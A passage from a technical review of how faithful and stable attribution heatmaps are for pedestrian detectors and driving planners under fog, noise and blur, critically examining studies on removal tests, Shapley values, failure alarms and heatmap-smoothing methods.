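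Hsieh and colleagues also compared how consistent the ranking of attribution methods was under each filling, whether the most important or the least important pixels were removed first. AIM was the most consistent in 30 of 48 settings, but most of these used sound or brain recordings. For images, AIM led in 5 of 9 settings and interpolation in the other 4. The top-ranked attribution method for images also depended on the filling. It was SmoothGrad-CAM++, a smoothed relative of Grad-CAM, with AIM, and Grad-CAM itself with black pixels or interpolation.

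AIM leaves the pedestrian at the kerb and adds a pattern to her coat that is designed to mislead the detector, so it doesn't test the effect of removing her. A large drop in the score shows that the detector is sensitive to such a pattern at that spot, but it might be just as sensitive to a pattern on a piece of road that it normally ignores. Adversarial filling is therefore a poor substitute for removing the pedestrian from the image. It works better as an additional check, and only with controls.

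### When the object and its surroundings each suffice

A removal test can miss an object that the model uses even if the filling is perfect. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian whenever it sees a person or a crossing:

f(person, crossing) = 1 if either is visible, and 0 if neither is

The score is 1 when both the person and the crossing are visible. Removing either one alone leaves it at 1, so each has a relative fall of zero and seems not to matter, but removing both reduces the score to 0. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to tests that delete features one after another in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, because whichever feature is deleted first looks useless.

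Shapley values treat the two equally. For the person, they average the gain with the crossing hidden and the gain with it visible:

φ = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½

The crossing also gets one half, so a heatmap based on Shapley values would divide the heat evenly between the pedestrian and the crossing. This result and the removal test are both correct, although they seem to conflict, because they measure different things. The removal test shows that the detector would report a pedestrian at an empty crossing. The Shapley value also reflects that the detector would find her in a street without a crossing.

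Shapley values also leave out information, because they don't distinguish a detector that accepts either the person or the crossing from one that needs both. If the detector needed both, f would be 1 only when both were visible. Each would again get one half, but removing either would now reduce the score to zero. The detector that accepts either reports people who aren't there, while the one that needs both misses people away from crossings. Comparing the scores with everything visible, with each part removed and with both removed distinguishes the two detectors.

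The verdict on detector B therefore needs two more measurements. Let the engineer also remove the crossing, and then both the crossing and the pedestrian. Two possible outcomes fit everything known so far:

| | She suffices alone | She does not suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Both visible | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pedestrian removed | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Crossing removed | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Both removed | 0.05 | 0.05 |
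| Her Shapley value | 0.265 | 0.04 |
| Her share of the two Shapley values | 48% | 7% |

If the pedestrian alone isn't enough to produce the model's output, an object share of 12 per cent is about right. If she is enough, 12 per cent is much too low for a heatmap that claims to approximate Shapley values, even though removing only her barely changes the output. The same applies to the earlier fog example, where the signal was 0.50 for the pedestrian and 0.53 for the crossing markings. Their Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.28 respectively.

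A street scene contains far more than two pieces of evidence, and researchers can't test every combination. The heatmap can help them choose where to start. If the heat has moved from the pedestrian to a patch of road, a natural first test is to remove both.

Retraining doesn't solve the problem. Some researchers delete the supposedly important features from all the training images, retrain the model, and check whether its accuracy drops. Blank patches are then no longer unusual inputs, because the model was trained on them. But Zhou and colleagues point out that a model that relied on only one feature may rely on another after retraining and be just as accurate, which would wrongly suggest that the original feature didn't matter. Testing a retrained model also can't show an auditor which features the existing detector uses.

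Trained models seem to have more evidence than they need. Lan and colleagues deleted a random 75 per cent of the image tokens, the pieces a vision-language model divides a picture into. On their main test, accuracy for two models fell by only about 3 per cent. They caution that the tokens have already exchanged information by that stage, so the remaining ones may still contain some of the information from the deleted ones.

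### Planted features that heatmaps miss

No published study appears to have measured both the share of the heatmap that falls on an object and the drop in the model's score when that object is removed, at several levels of fog or rain. The best evidence that heatmaps omit things a trained model uses comes from an experiment on clean images by Zhou and colleagues, who arranged the data so that the networks had to use a known feature.

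They took photographs of pairs of bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the birds could predict the label. Then they altered every image that had one of the two labels in the same way, for example by adding a watermark or by blurring, brightening or adding noise to part of the image. A network could score well on new images only by using that alteration. Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95 per cent. In the heatmaps for these 70, nearly all the heat should lie in the region where the alteration can appear. They measured this in the same way as object share, with that region in place of the object.

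None of the five methods (raw gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed close to 100 per cent of its heat in the relevant region. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent for regions that covered 40 per cent of the image on average. Evenly spread heat would score 40 per cent. Methods were often better at highlighting a watermark that was present than the empty spot where its absence decided the label.

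The training data guarantee that the networks use the region, so no removal test is needed and the problem of unusual images doesn't arise. Zhang and colleagues object to this kind of design because a network may learn only some of the planted features. One of their networks reached perfect accuracy using objects near the edge of the image while ignoring equally informative ones in the centre. A correct heatmap therefore may not highlight every planted pixel, but the objection doesn't justify the heatmaps here, because any part of the watermark that a network uses lies inside the region and nothing outside it helps to predict the label.

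Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the feature was, which is their closest test to fog. They trained networks in groups of five, keeping the type and region of the alteration the same within each group but varying its strength, for example by using larger or smaller type for a watermark. As long as a network relies on the feature, its visibility shouldn't affect the share. But SHAP's share for watermarks rose with visibility, so SHAP was worst at finding the least visible watermarks, which a person would also be most likely to miss. The other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend.

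A faint watermark is only partly comparable to a pedestrian in fog, because the experiment trained a separate network on images at each level of visibility. A detector in fog is a single network looking at worse images than those it learned from. Woerl and colleagues also found that heatmaps vary a lot between copies of the same network, so with five networks per group, differences between training runs could hide a moderate trend.

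A further experiment kept some of the link between bird and label, so that the networks could use both the bird and the alteration. If 80 per cent of the labels remain correct, the bird alone allows an accuracy of at most 0.8, the alteration alone allows 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The Shapley value of the alteration is then at least ½ · (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35 out of a total of 0.5, or 70 per cent. As the birds became more informative, the share that SHAP assigned to watermarks fell, as the theory predicts. Its share for the other alterations did not, so even a method meant to approximate Shapley values can fail to show how a network divides its reliance between an object and its surroundings.

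### Foliage and rubble that attract the heat

Something in front of an object can draw the heat away from the parts still visible. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, covered parts of car photographs with irregular patches of plain grey, vegetation, rubble or smoke. Their classifier, built on the vision transformer DINOv2, had to distinguish 196 types of car. They made the heatmaps with EigenGrad-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. Within each row of their examples, the patches have the same shape and differ only in texture.

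The heat stayed mostly on the visible parts of the car when the patches were grey, but often moved onto the patches when they were filled with vegetation or rubble. The comparison is well designed to isolate texture, but it relies on a few example images and doesn't measure the heat on the car. It also omits heatmaps for smoke, the filling most like fog. Wet leaves or mud on a camera would match the textures in the examples more closely than weather in the air.

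These examples do not necessarily show heatmaps omitting cars that the classifier still used. Vegetation and rubble reduced the classifier's accuracy more than grey patches did, so their texture affected its output. Heat on the leaves may therefore correctly show that they disturb the classifier. Gijzen and colleagues did not test whether the classifier still relied on the visible bonnet and wheels, which would have required removing those parts too.

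### Attention can rise while answers lean on the scene

Degrading an object in an image doesn't always reduce a model's attention to it. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to name the object at given coordinates in a photograph. They added moderate or severe noise to the object, its surroundings or the whole image. In one small model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, they also measured how much attention went to the object compared with the rest of the image.

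When the model named the object correctly, moderate noise on the object tended to increase attention to it, mainly in the middle layers. Severe noise on the object reduced that attention, a reversal that a test with a single noise level would miss. Noise on the surroundings alone raised attention to the object at both noise levels.

When the noise was on the object, the model's correct answers were closer in meaning to the type of scene, such as "office", than its correct answers about clean images were. Merlo and colleagues conclude that the model compensates for the damage by relying more on context. If so, moderate noise increased both the model's attention to the object and its reliance on the surroundings, and someone who used attention to measure reliance would wrongly conclude that the model relied less on the surroundings.

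That conclusion needs some care because the two groups of correct answers cover different images. Across all the models tested, moderate noise on the object reduced accuracy on the original photographs from about 0.8 to 0.5. The remaining correct answers may come mostly from typical objects in typical scenes, where the object's name would be close to the scene label anyway. The prompt also contains the object's coordinates, so the model, unlike a detector, doesn't have to find it. Attention weights are also not an attribution heatmap. Measuring what the model's answers depended on would have required removing the object and its surroundings in turn.

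### Reliance on the object as noise increases

The study nearest to a removal test across severities dates from 2022. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, drew object outlines on about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. They added Gaussian noise either inside the outline or outside it, at seven levels, and compared the accuracy of many networks under the two conditions. Their measure is relative foreground sensitivity:

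RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā is their mean. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that mean, so RFS runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. If accuracy is 0.6 with a noisy object and 0.8 with a noisy background, the mean is 0.7 and RFS is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33.

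RFS rose with the noise level in transformers but stayed mostly the same in ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers adapt by relying less on the background as corruption gets worse, which would be reassuring for pedestrian detection in bad weather.

However, the noise covered only one part of the image, unlike fog, which covers all of it. The weakest noise had a standard deviation of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to level 2 of ImageNet-C, and the strongest reached 0.82, which leaves very little of the region visible. Adding noise that strong is similar to removing the object or the background from an otherwise clean photograph. The rise in RFS may therefore mean that transformers cope well without a background as long as the object is clear. A separate test fits this reading, since transformers also did well when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey.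 Neither test shows whether a transformer still relies on an object that is as noisy as its surroundings.

Moayeri and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with the object outlines. The average overlap was similar for all the networks, although their RFS values differed widely. For example, ResNets trained to withstand adversarial attacks had a much lower RFS than ordinary ones. The researchers measured overlap with the outline rather than object share, and they added noise to objects rather than removing them. But an auditor who had only the average overlap would have missed large differences in how much these networks depended on the object.

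## Can a shift in the explanation warn that a driving system is about to fail?

A heatmap can warn of a failure even if it is wrong about which pixels matter. If heatmaps usually changed shortly before a detector stopped detecting a pedestrian, an engineer could treat the change as a warning. Its usefulness would depend on the rates of false alarms and missed failures. Driving systems also need different heatmaps from classifiers because they output boxes and paths rather than class labels.

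### Heatmaps for a box or a path

A detection consists of a box and a list of class scores, and a heatmap for it has to account for both. D-RISE, a common method for detectors, hides random parts of the image, runs the detector again, and looks for the new detection that is most similar to the original:

similarity = IoU(B, B′) · cos(c, c′)

B and c are the original box and its class scores, and B′ and c′ are those of a detection in the masked image. IoU is the intersection over union of the two boxes, and cos is the cosine similarity of the class scores. The heatmap is the average of the masks, weighted by this similarity.

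Suppose that hiding the kerb leaves the pedestrian's class scores unchanged but stretches her box downwards, so that its IoU with the original box is 0.7. The similarity then drops from 1 to 0.7, and the kerb receives heat because it helps to place the box. Some heat outside her outline is therefore legitimate, but the pedestrian should still matter most because she is the object in the box.

With a planner, it is much less clear which objects should matter. A planner's output is a path, a series of points that the car should reach at set times. The path can depend on the car ahead, a traffic light, the lane markings and a pedestrian all at once. If removing the pedestrian doesn't change the path, that is fine when she is standing still well clear of the road, but dangerous when she is stepping off the kerb. Her object share could be low in both cases, so an auditor first has to decide which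 objects should affect the path in that scene.

The target score also has to reduce a path to one number. A common choice is the distance between the original path and the path predicted after part of the image is removed. That distance is the same whether the removal makes the car drive two metres further or two metres to the left, so the heatmap shows which parts of the image influence the path but not in which direction.

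### A detector before and after blur and noise

The documentation of NRTK, a toolkit that simulates image degradation, includes a worked example of how to compare a detector's heatmaps. The example uses XAITK-Saliency, a library of attribution methods, with a YOLO detector on 26 drone photographs of streets. It applies Gaussian blur and salt noise, which turns random pixels white, at five strengths each. The weakest setting of each leaves the image unchanged and serves as the reference. The strongest salt noise turns half of the pixels white.

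For every version of a photograph, the software runs the detector and computes D-RISE heatmaps for up to ten detections. Each heatmap uses 150 random masks on a 7 by 7 grid. The software then keeps pixels scoring above 0.8 and measures how well they match the object's hand-drawn box. The example displays the heatmaps for one object at each strength, one below another, for comparison by eye.

In the blurred images, the detector's confidence fell only slightly and the heatmap became more concentrated on the object. Salt noise cut the confidence sharply, and the heat moved to areas with pedestrians, then near the top right of the image, and then to the top left. NRTK's documentation attributes this to the model shifting its attention to irrelevant regions.

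The code could also produce this result by explaining the wrong detection. It pairs each detection with the hand-drawn box it overlaps most, however small the overlap, and pairs a detection that overlaps nothing with the first box in the list. To find "the same" object in the noisy image, the code takes the first detection paired with that object's box. This might be a false detection in the top right corner, in which case the heat there would be correct. The pictures show only the hand-drawn box, so a reader can't check which detection the heatmap explains. An engineer can avoid the problem by giving D-RISE the box and class scores from the clean image as the target at every noise level.

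The code also fills the hidden cells with a colour that appears to be unintended. It multiplies the mean colour, a dark grey of (95, 96, 93), by 255 and stores the result in eight bits, which produces a lighter grey of (161, 160, 163). The comparison between noise levels is still consistent because they all use the same grey. The example also uses the same 150 masks each time, which is good practice. But 150 is few for a method that usually needs thousands, so a second run with different masks would show how far the heat moves by chance.

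The detector found nothing in 6 of the 26 photographs at the strongest blur and in 3 at the strongest noise. An alarm should predict these failures, but the example produces no heatmaps for them. The example also doesn't test fog or rain.

### Concentrated heat and planning errors

*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of heatmaps as a warning for planners. It covers BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, three networks that plan a car's path using images from six cameras around the car. The planners proposed paths for the 150 validation scenes in nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, but never steered a car.

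Their attribution method divides all six images into superpixels and scores any set S of them by two criteria:

F(S) = λ₂ · ‖path without S − original path‖ − λ₁ · ‖path with only S − original path‖

A good set changes the path a lot when it is hidden and preserves the path when everything else is hidden. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance these two effects. Testing every set would take too long, so the method first joins neighbouring superpixels into groups and adds the most useful group at each step. It then ranks the superpixels inside each group in the same way. A superpixel's heat is how much F rises when the method adds that superpixel.

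Yang and colleagues suspected that a planner is at risk when it relies on very little of what the cameras see. They reduced each set of six heatmaps to three numbers that measure such over-reliance:

- Entropy, −Σ p · log p over all pixels, where p is a pixel's share of the total heat. It is about 16 for heat spread evenly over six nuScenes images and 4.6 lower if all the heat sits evenly on 1 per cent of the pixels.
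- Spatial variance, the average squared distance of the heat from its centre within each camera image. A low value means that the heat is clustered.
- The Gini coefficient across cameras, which is 0 if all six receive equal heat and 0.83 if one camera receives everything.

They compared these numbers with two kinds of planning error: the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and whether the planned path ran into an obstacle. For collisions, they report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sample with a collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sample without one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

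| | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with path error: entropy | 0.285 | 0.219 | 0.035 |
| Correlation with path error: spatial variance | 0.093 | 0.197 | 0.298 |
| Correlation with path error: Gini coefficient | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.048 |
| Correlation with path error: all three | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| Collision AUROC: all three | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Collision AUROC on unseen scenes | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.779 |
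| Collision AUROC with RISE heatmaps | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.728 |
| Seconds per sample | 268 | 1,270 | 174 |

The signal does predict path error, but weakly, since a rank correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in ranks. It predicts collisions better, and it still works on scenes that were not used to fit the risk score. RISE, the random-masking method that D-RISE builds on, gave a weaker signal in the same direction. Entropy is the most informative measure for BridgeAD and UniAD but is almost unrelated to GenAD's path error, so an engineer would have to refit the alarm for each new planner.

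Yang and colleagues also checked how well the score picks out the worst 10 per cent of paths in unseen scenes. They published recall and precision, from which the miss and false-alarm rates follow:

| Share of samples flagged | Bad paths missed | Other paths flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78–83% | 3–4% |
| 10% | 58–60% | 6–7% |
| 20% | 36–39% | 15% |

This is roughly three to four times better than flagging at random, but not nearly good enough for an alarm in a moving car. nuScenes provides two annotated samples per second. An alarm that flagged 10 per cent of these samples would miss most of the bad paths and still give a false warning about every eight seconds on average, though the false warnings would probably cluster.

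In some cases, simple measurements of the scene predict error at least as well as the heatmaps do. For UniAD, the car's current speed alone had a correlation of 0.399 with path error, compared with 0.299 for the three heatmap numbers together. A fast car covers more ground, so its errors in metres tend to be larger, and the speedometer already provides its speed. Combining the heatmap numbers with speed and nine other scene measurements raised the correlation to 0.478, so the heatmaps did add information.

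For the other planners, Yang and colleagues report that the ten scene measurements predict little. The GenAD result looks wrong, because the ten together had a collision AUROC of 0.477, which is worse than guessing, although speed alone reached 0.648. That is hard to explain if the researchers fitted and tested the combined model on the same scenes, as in their main results. The heatmaps' advantage over simple measurements is therefore uncertain for GenAD. The study also does not compare the heatmaps with the planner's own confidence.

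The nuScenes dataset includes some drives in rain and at night, but the published results pool all conditions, so they don't show how weather affects the alarm. The researchers also added no fog or noise. The alarm responds to how concentrated a single heatmap is, rather than to a shift from an earlier one. It therefore needs no clear image for comparison, but it could fail in bad weather. If noise scattered the heat evenly over the six images, entropy and spatial variance would rise, and the alarm would report a lower risk.

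The method is too slow to use on the road for now. It takes between 3 and 21 minutes per sample because it has to run the planner on many masked images. Yang and colleagues name this as their main limitation. EAGLE, a slower search that finds more faithful heatmaps, took up to 106 minutes per sample, and they did not test whether its heatmaps predict failures better.

### When the stated reason changes

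Some driving models produce an explanation along with the path. Alpamayo R1, which has 10 billion parameters, outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a sentence giving a reason for it, such as slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether a change in this sentence indicates that disturbing the image has also changed the path. Because the model's explanations are sentences, the results don't show how a heatmap would behave.

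The study tested the model on 1,996 driving scenes, first with clean images and then under eight disturbances, which did not include rain: four strengths of Gaussian noise, a darker image, a brighter image, light fog and heavy fog. The alarm went off if the sentence differed from the clean one by even one word. A path change counted as unsafe if the clean and disturbed paths were more than 5 metres apart by the study's measure.

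| Disturbance | Sentences changed | Added error against the true path | Unsafe changes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 0.06 m | 23.5% | 3.7% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 0.09 m | 40.0% | 10.2% |
| Darker | 39.0% | 0.05 m | 36.5% | 12.8% |
| Brighter | 31.9% | 0.06 m | 27.2% | 10.2% |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 18.1% | 0.01 m | 21.3% | 4.1% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 35.0% | 0.07 m | 39.9% | 11.3% |
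| Noise, σ = 50 | 45.4% | 0.15 m | 37.6% | 18.9% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 52.7% | 0.30 m | 36.7% | 27.1% |

The model's path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the sentence changed and 4.1 metres when it did not. These figures measure the distance between the model's clean path and its disturbed path, not the distance from the path the car should have taken. The study does not report the error against the true path separately for changed and unchanged sentences. In the darker images, 39 per cent of the sentences changed and more than half of the paths moved by over 5 metres, but the average error rose by only 5 centimetres, from a base of 2 metres. Many of the new paths must therefore have been about as good as the old ones.

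The distances also look larger than they are, because the formula in *Lost in Fog* takes the square root of the summed squared distances between two paths at all 64 points. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives a typical gap per point of 2.7 metres when the sentence changed (from a distance of 21.8 metres) and 0.5 metres when it did not. The published errors confirm that the distances can't be average gaps per point. If both paths are on average about 2 metres from the true path, they can't be much more than 4 metres from each other on average, yet the mean distance over all pairs is 10.2 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a deviation of 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, but by their formula it corresponds to about 0.6 metres per point. The gap may well be larger towards the end of the path.

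The reported correlation of 0.99 between changed sentences and changed paths comes from eight points, one average for each disturbance. It shows that disturbances that change more sentences also move the paths further, but it is weak evidence about a single moment on the road, because averaging over 1,996 scenes removes nearly all the scatter. The correlation over the 15,968 individual pairs is 0.53. The correlation between the share of changed sentences and the added error against the true path, calculated from the eight rows in the table, is about 0.80, and most of it is due to the heaviest noise.

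The study's case is stronger because the link also holds within each disturbance, where every scene received the same treatment. In light fog, paths moved 13.5 times as far when the sentence changed as when it stayed the same, and under the heaviest noise they moved 2.7 times as far. A change in the sentence is therefore more informative than the presence of fog alone, though it is least informative when the image is most degraded.

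Random sampling may explain part of the link. Alpamayo R1 picks its words partly at random, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj used the same random seed for the clean and the disturbed image to rule out differences between runs. But a slight change in the word probabilities can still select a different word from the same random number. If the model then draws random numbers for the path from the same sequence, a longer or shorter sentence would also change the numbers used for the path. The sentence and path would change together even if the disturbance had affected neither the model's perception of the road nor the quality of the path. Running the clean images again with other seeds would show how often this happens.

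The alarm can't yet work in a car, because it needs the clean version of a foggy image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing sentences from consecutive moments or training a small classifier to predict large deviations, but have tested neither. The model also takes 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor.

### Manipulated traffic signs and plain confidence

Work on deliberate attacks includes the comparison that both driving studies lack. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect manipulated photographs of German traffic signs from their heatmaps. Their classifier, a small network, was 90 per cent accurate on clean 32-by-32-pixel images. The figures here come from the January 2026 preprint; a peer-reviewed version followed in March.

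The detector, NoiseCAM, compares two variants of Grad-CAM. One gives each feature map a single weight, while the other weights every cell separately. NoiseCAM subtracts the second set of weights from the first and uses the heat that remains, on the theory that it comes from the manipulation. An image counts as manipulated if its score exceeds the median score of images with ordinary Gaussian noise.

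Because the threshold is a median, half of the images used to set it lie above it, so the alarm would go off for about half of all harmless noisy images of the same kind. In the first test, NoiseCAM had a recall of 38.1 per cent, a precision of 43.2 per cent and an accuracy of 44.0 per cent, which together imply a false-alarm rate of about 50 per cent. It therefore missed 62 per cent of the manipulated images and was more likely to flag a harmless image than a manipulated one. Its AUROC was 0.392, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

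A second test used a standard attack at four strengths, with thresholds set on separate images. The table compares NoiseCAM with an alarm based only on the classifier's confidence. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published figures, assuming that half of the images were manipulated.

| | NoiseCAM | Confidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.52–0.53 | 0.78–0.83 |
| Manipulated images missed | 55–68% | under 10% |
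| False alarms | 26–42% | roughly 55–85% |
| Accuracy | 51.8–52.9% | 57.1–67.1% |

NoiseCAM missed more images as the attack grew stronger, even though the classifier made more mistakes. The heat often stayed on the sign and became only slightly weaker or more diffuse. The confidence alarm raised too many false alarms at its chosen threshold, but its higher AUROC means it separates the two groups far better overall, and an engineer could reduce the false alarms with a stricter threshold. Pan and colleagues state that it was less accurate than the heatmap methods, but their own figures contradict this. They also report in the abstract that NoiseCAM identified manipulated images in about 53 per cent of cases, but that figure is its accuracy over all images, including unmanipulated ones.

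This result can't be applied to driving in fog, because these attacks differ from the effects of weather and tiny images make coarse heatmaps even less informative. It does show why an alarm based on heatmaps needs to be compared with the model's confidence, which every classifier and most detectors already output.

### Conditions for a useful alarm

An early change in the heatmap is not enough to warn of a failure, because an engineer also needs to know how often heatmaps change as much without any failure afterwards. An unreviewed 2025 coursework report by Stanford students found that the overlap between heatmaps fell before accuracy did. This order is expected, because mild noise can change which pixels are brightest in a heatmap almost immediately, as Ghorbani and colleagues found, while accuracy changes only when an image's top class changes. The top class's lead over the runner-up also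 has to shrink to zero before the label can switch, so a plain confidence measure would often give an early warning too.

Even a fairly low false-alarm rate can make an alarm useless if failures are rare. In *Lost in Fog*, 83 per cent of alarms were correct, but 44 per cent of the path changes in the test counted as unsafe. Suppose only 1 per cent were unsafe in ordinary driving, and the alarm still missed 35 per cent of unsafe changes and gave false alarms for about 10 per cent of safe ones. In 10,000 path changes, it would catch 65 of the 100 unsafe ones and give about 1,010 false alarms, so only 6 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

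Faithfulness matters less for an alarm than for an explanation, but an unfaithful heatmap makes the alarm less reliable. In the linear fog example, the object's share of the heatmap fell only because fog added brightness. If fog also caused failures in the test data, an alarm based on this share would appear to work. But it would only be detecting fog, which simpler methods can do with less computation, and it might miss a failure that left the image's brightness unchanged. Tests should therefore compare the alarm with a measurement of image contrast or noise, as well as with the car's speed.

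A fair test would run all the alarms on the same drives, set each to the same false-alarm rate, and compare how many failures each one misses. It should then add the heatmap to the confidence score and check whether the combination misses fewer. It also has to set the thresholds on other drives and report results separately for clear weather, fog and rain, because an alarm tuned in clear air might sound continuously in fog.

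Confidence and the heatmap would not be enough to identify some failures, even together. The hypothetical detectors A and B had the same score and object share in fog, so an alarm based on either signal or both would treat them alike.

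## Can heatmaps be made to stay on the right object?

In fog, the heatmaps for detectors A and B both put only 12 per cent of their heat on the pedestrian, but the detectors need different repairs. Detector A still relies on her, so an engineer should look for a steadier attribution method. Detector B no longer relies on her, so it needs retraining until fog has less effect on the evidence it uses. An engineer could also train either detector to reproduce its clear-air heatmap in fog. That could put the heat back on the pedestrian for both detectors, but detector B might still report pedestrians on an empty kerb.

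### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad steadies a heatmap without changing the model, by averaging the gradient g over n copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise εₖ:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ g(x + εₖ), summed over the n copies

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image helps when the gradient jumps between similar images. In the earlier example, where the score is the larger of two pixel values, the raw gradient puts all the heat on the first pixel for the image (0.51, 0.50) and all of it on the second for (0.50, 0.51). If the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first pixel is the larger one in about 53 per cent of the copies of the first image and 47 per cent of the copies of the second, so its share of the heat changes by about 6 percentage points instead of 100.

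The averaged heatmap describes a smoothed version of the model, whose score is the original model's average score over the noisy copies of the image. Adding more noise makes the heatmap steadier but moves the copies further from the image the engineer wants to explain.

Averaging heatmaps over noisy copies of an image can't correct for fog, because every copy has the same fog in it. In the linear fog example, all copies have the same gradient, so averaging gradient times input leaves the object's share at a misleading 58 per cent. The method also needs one backward pass per copy, and the remaining randomness shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many.

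### Adding evidence from covered regions

Dual-Evidence Attribution, which Sakib and colleagues introduced with their segmentation benchmark, supplements the gradient with direct tests of the model. It computes two heatmaps and scales both from 0 to 1. The gradient map G comes from Seg-XRes-CAM. For the intervention map R, the software covers the cells of a 14 by 14 grid one at a time and records how far the target score falls. It then blends the two:

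heat = α · G · (1 + β · R) + (1 − α) · R, with α = 0.65 and β = 0.35

A pixel at full strength in both maps gets 1.23, one that only the gradient marks gets 0.65, and one that only the covering test marks gets 0.35. These weights put objects that the gradient misses at a disadvantage. Suppose that in fog the gradient marks only the road, while the covering test marks only a pedestrian. The blend restores the pedestrian to the heatmap, but at little more than half the brightness of the road. The pedestrian would be brighter than the road only if α were below 0.5, and Sakib and colleagues report an advantage over the gradient map for α from 0.5 to 0.8.

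The blend of the intervention and gradient maps scores between the two on most measures. Covering the hottest pixels inside objects on Pascal VOC lowered the score by about 52 per cent for the intervention map and 29 per cent for the gradient map, but the gradient map had the higher stability score, 0.98 against 0.82. The blend also produced larger drops than Seg-Grad-CAM, an older gradient method, in all 15 runs that compared them.

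The blend did less well on the reverse test, which starts from a uniform image, restores only the hottest fifth of the object's pixels, and measures the gain in the score. On SBD, the gain was 0.114 with the blend and 0.226 with the gradient map alone, though on Pascal VOC the blend was slightly ahead (0.074 against 0.060). Sakib and colleagues argue that this test favours broad heatmaps and don't rank methods by it.

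The main drawback is computing time. A 14 by 14 grid has 196 cells, so each heatmap needs up to 196 extra evaluations of the covered images. Sakib and colleagues still prefer the gradient map when time is short, but an auditor working on stored images can probably wait. The blend also misses thin structures, such as distant pedestrians, partly because each cell is 16 pixels wide. None of the tests used fog or rain.

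### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues change the network and keep the attribution method the same. In adversarial training, the software searches for a small change to each training image that raises the network's error as much as possible. It takes repeated steps along the gradient, keeping every pixel within a fixed limit ε of its original value. The software then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the changed images. This training should make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, which they link to steadier gradients through an argument about curvature.

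They also insert a smoothing block after the first layer or block of layers. It blurs each feature map F with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the originals:

output = F + mix(blur(F))

Adversarial training made the heatmaps sparser and more stable under Gaussian noise, and smoothing made them even more stable, particularly on ImageNette at moderate and high noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini index of the raw-gradient heatmaps from 0.49 to 0.68. The index is 0 when heat is spread evenly and close to 1 when a single pixel has all of it.

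The trade-off also appears in relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the heatmap by the change in the network's logits. The score is the largest ratio found among small changes to the image that leave the prediction the same, so lower is better. The table gives this score for raw gradients, along with accuracy on clean images.

| | Normal training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
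|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Relative output stability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Relative output stability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative output stability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

By this measure, smoothing recovers only part of the lost stability, although Bhusal and colleagues describe it as restoring stability. The main results for Integrated Gradients show the same order on all three datasets. One figure is uncertain because the smoothed network scores 4.36 on CIFAR-10 in these results but 4.16 in another table, which would beat normal training's 4.25. Some of the differences are also very small, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between training runs.

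Part of the trade-off may come from the measure, which divides the heatmap's change by the logits' change. Adversarial training is meant to make the logits change less. If the heatmap's change falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while the logits' change falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio rises from 2 to 3 even though the heatmap has become steadier. The formula also divides each pixel's change by its original score, so the many near-zero pixels of a sparse heatmap can inflate the result.

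The loss of accuracy is the bigger problem for a safety-critical system. On ImageNette, the error rate rose from 3.7 to 33.4 per cent, although the training allowed each pixel to change by only one brightness level out of 255. That is a surprisingly large increase for such a small change, and the training set-up may partly explain it.

In a user study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated heatmaps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their trust in the classification at 3.14 for the smoothed networks and 2.02 for the normally trained ones. They trusted the smoothed networks more even though those networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets, so the ratings are evidence only of the heatmaps' plausibility.

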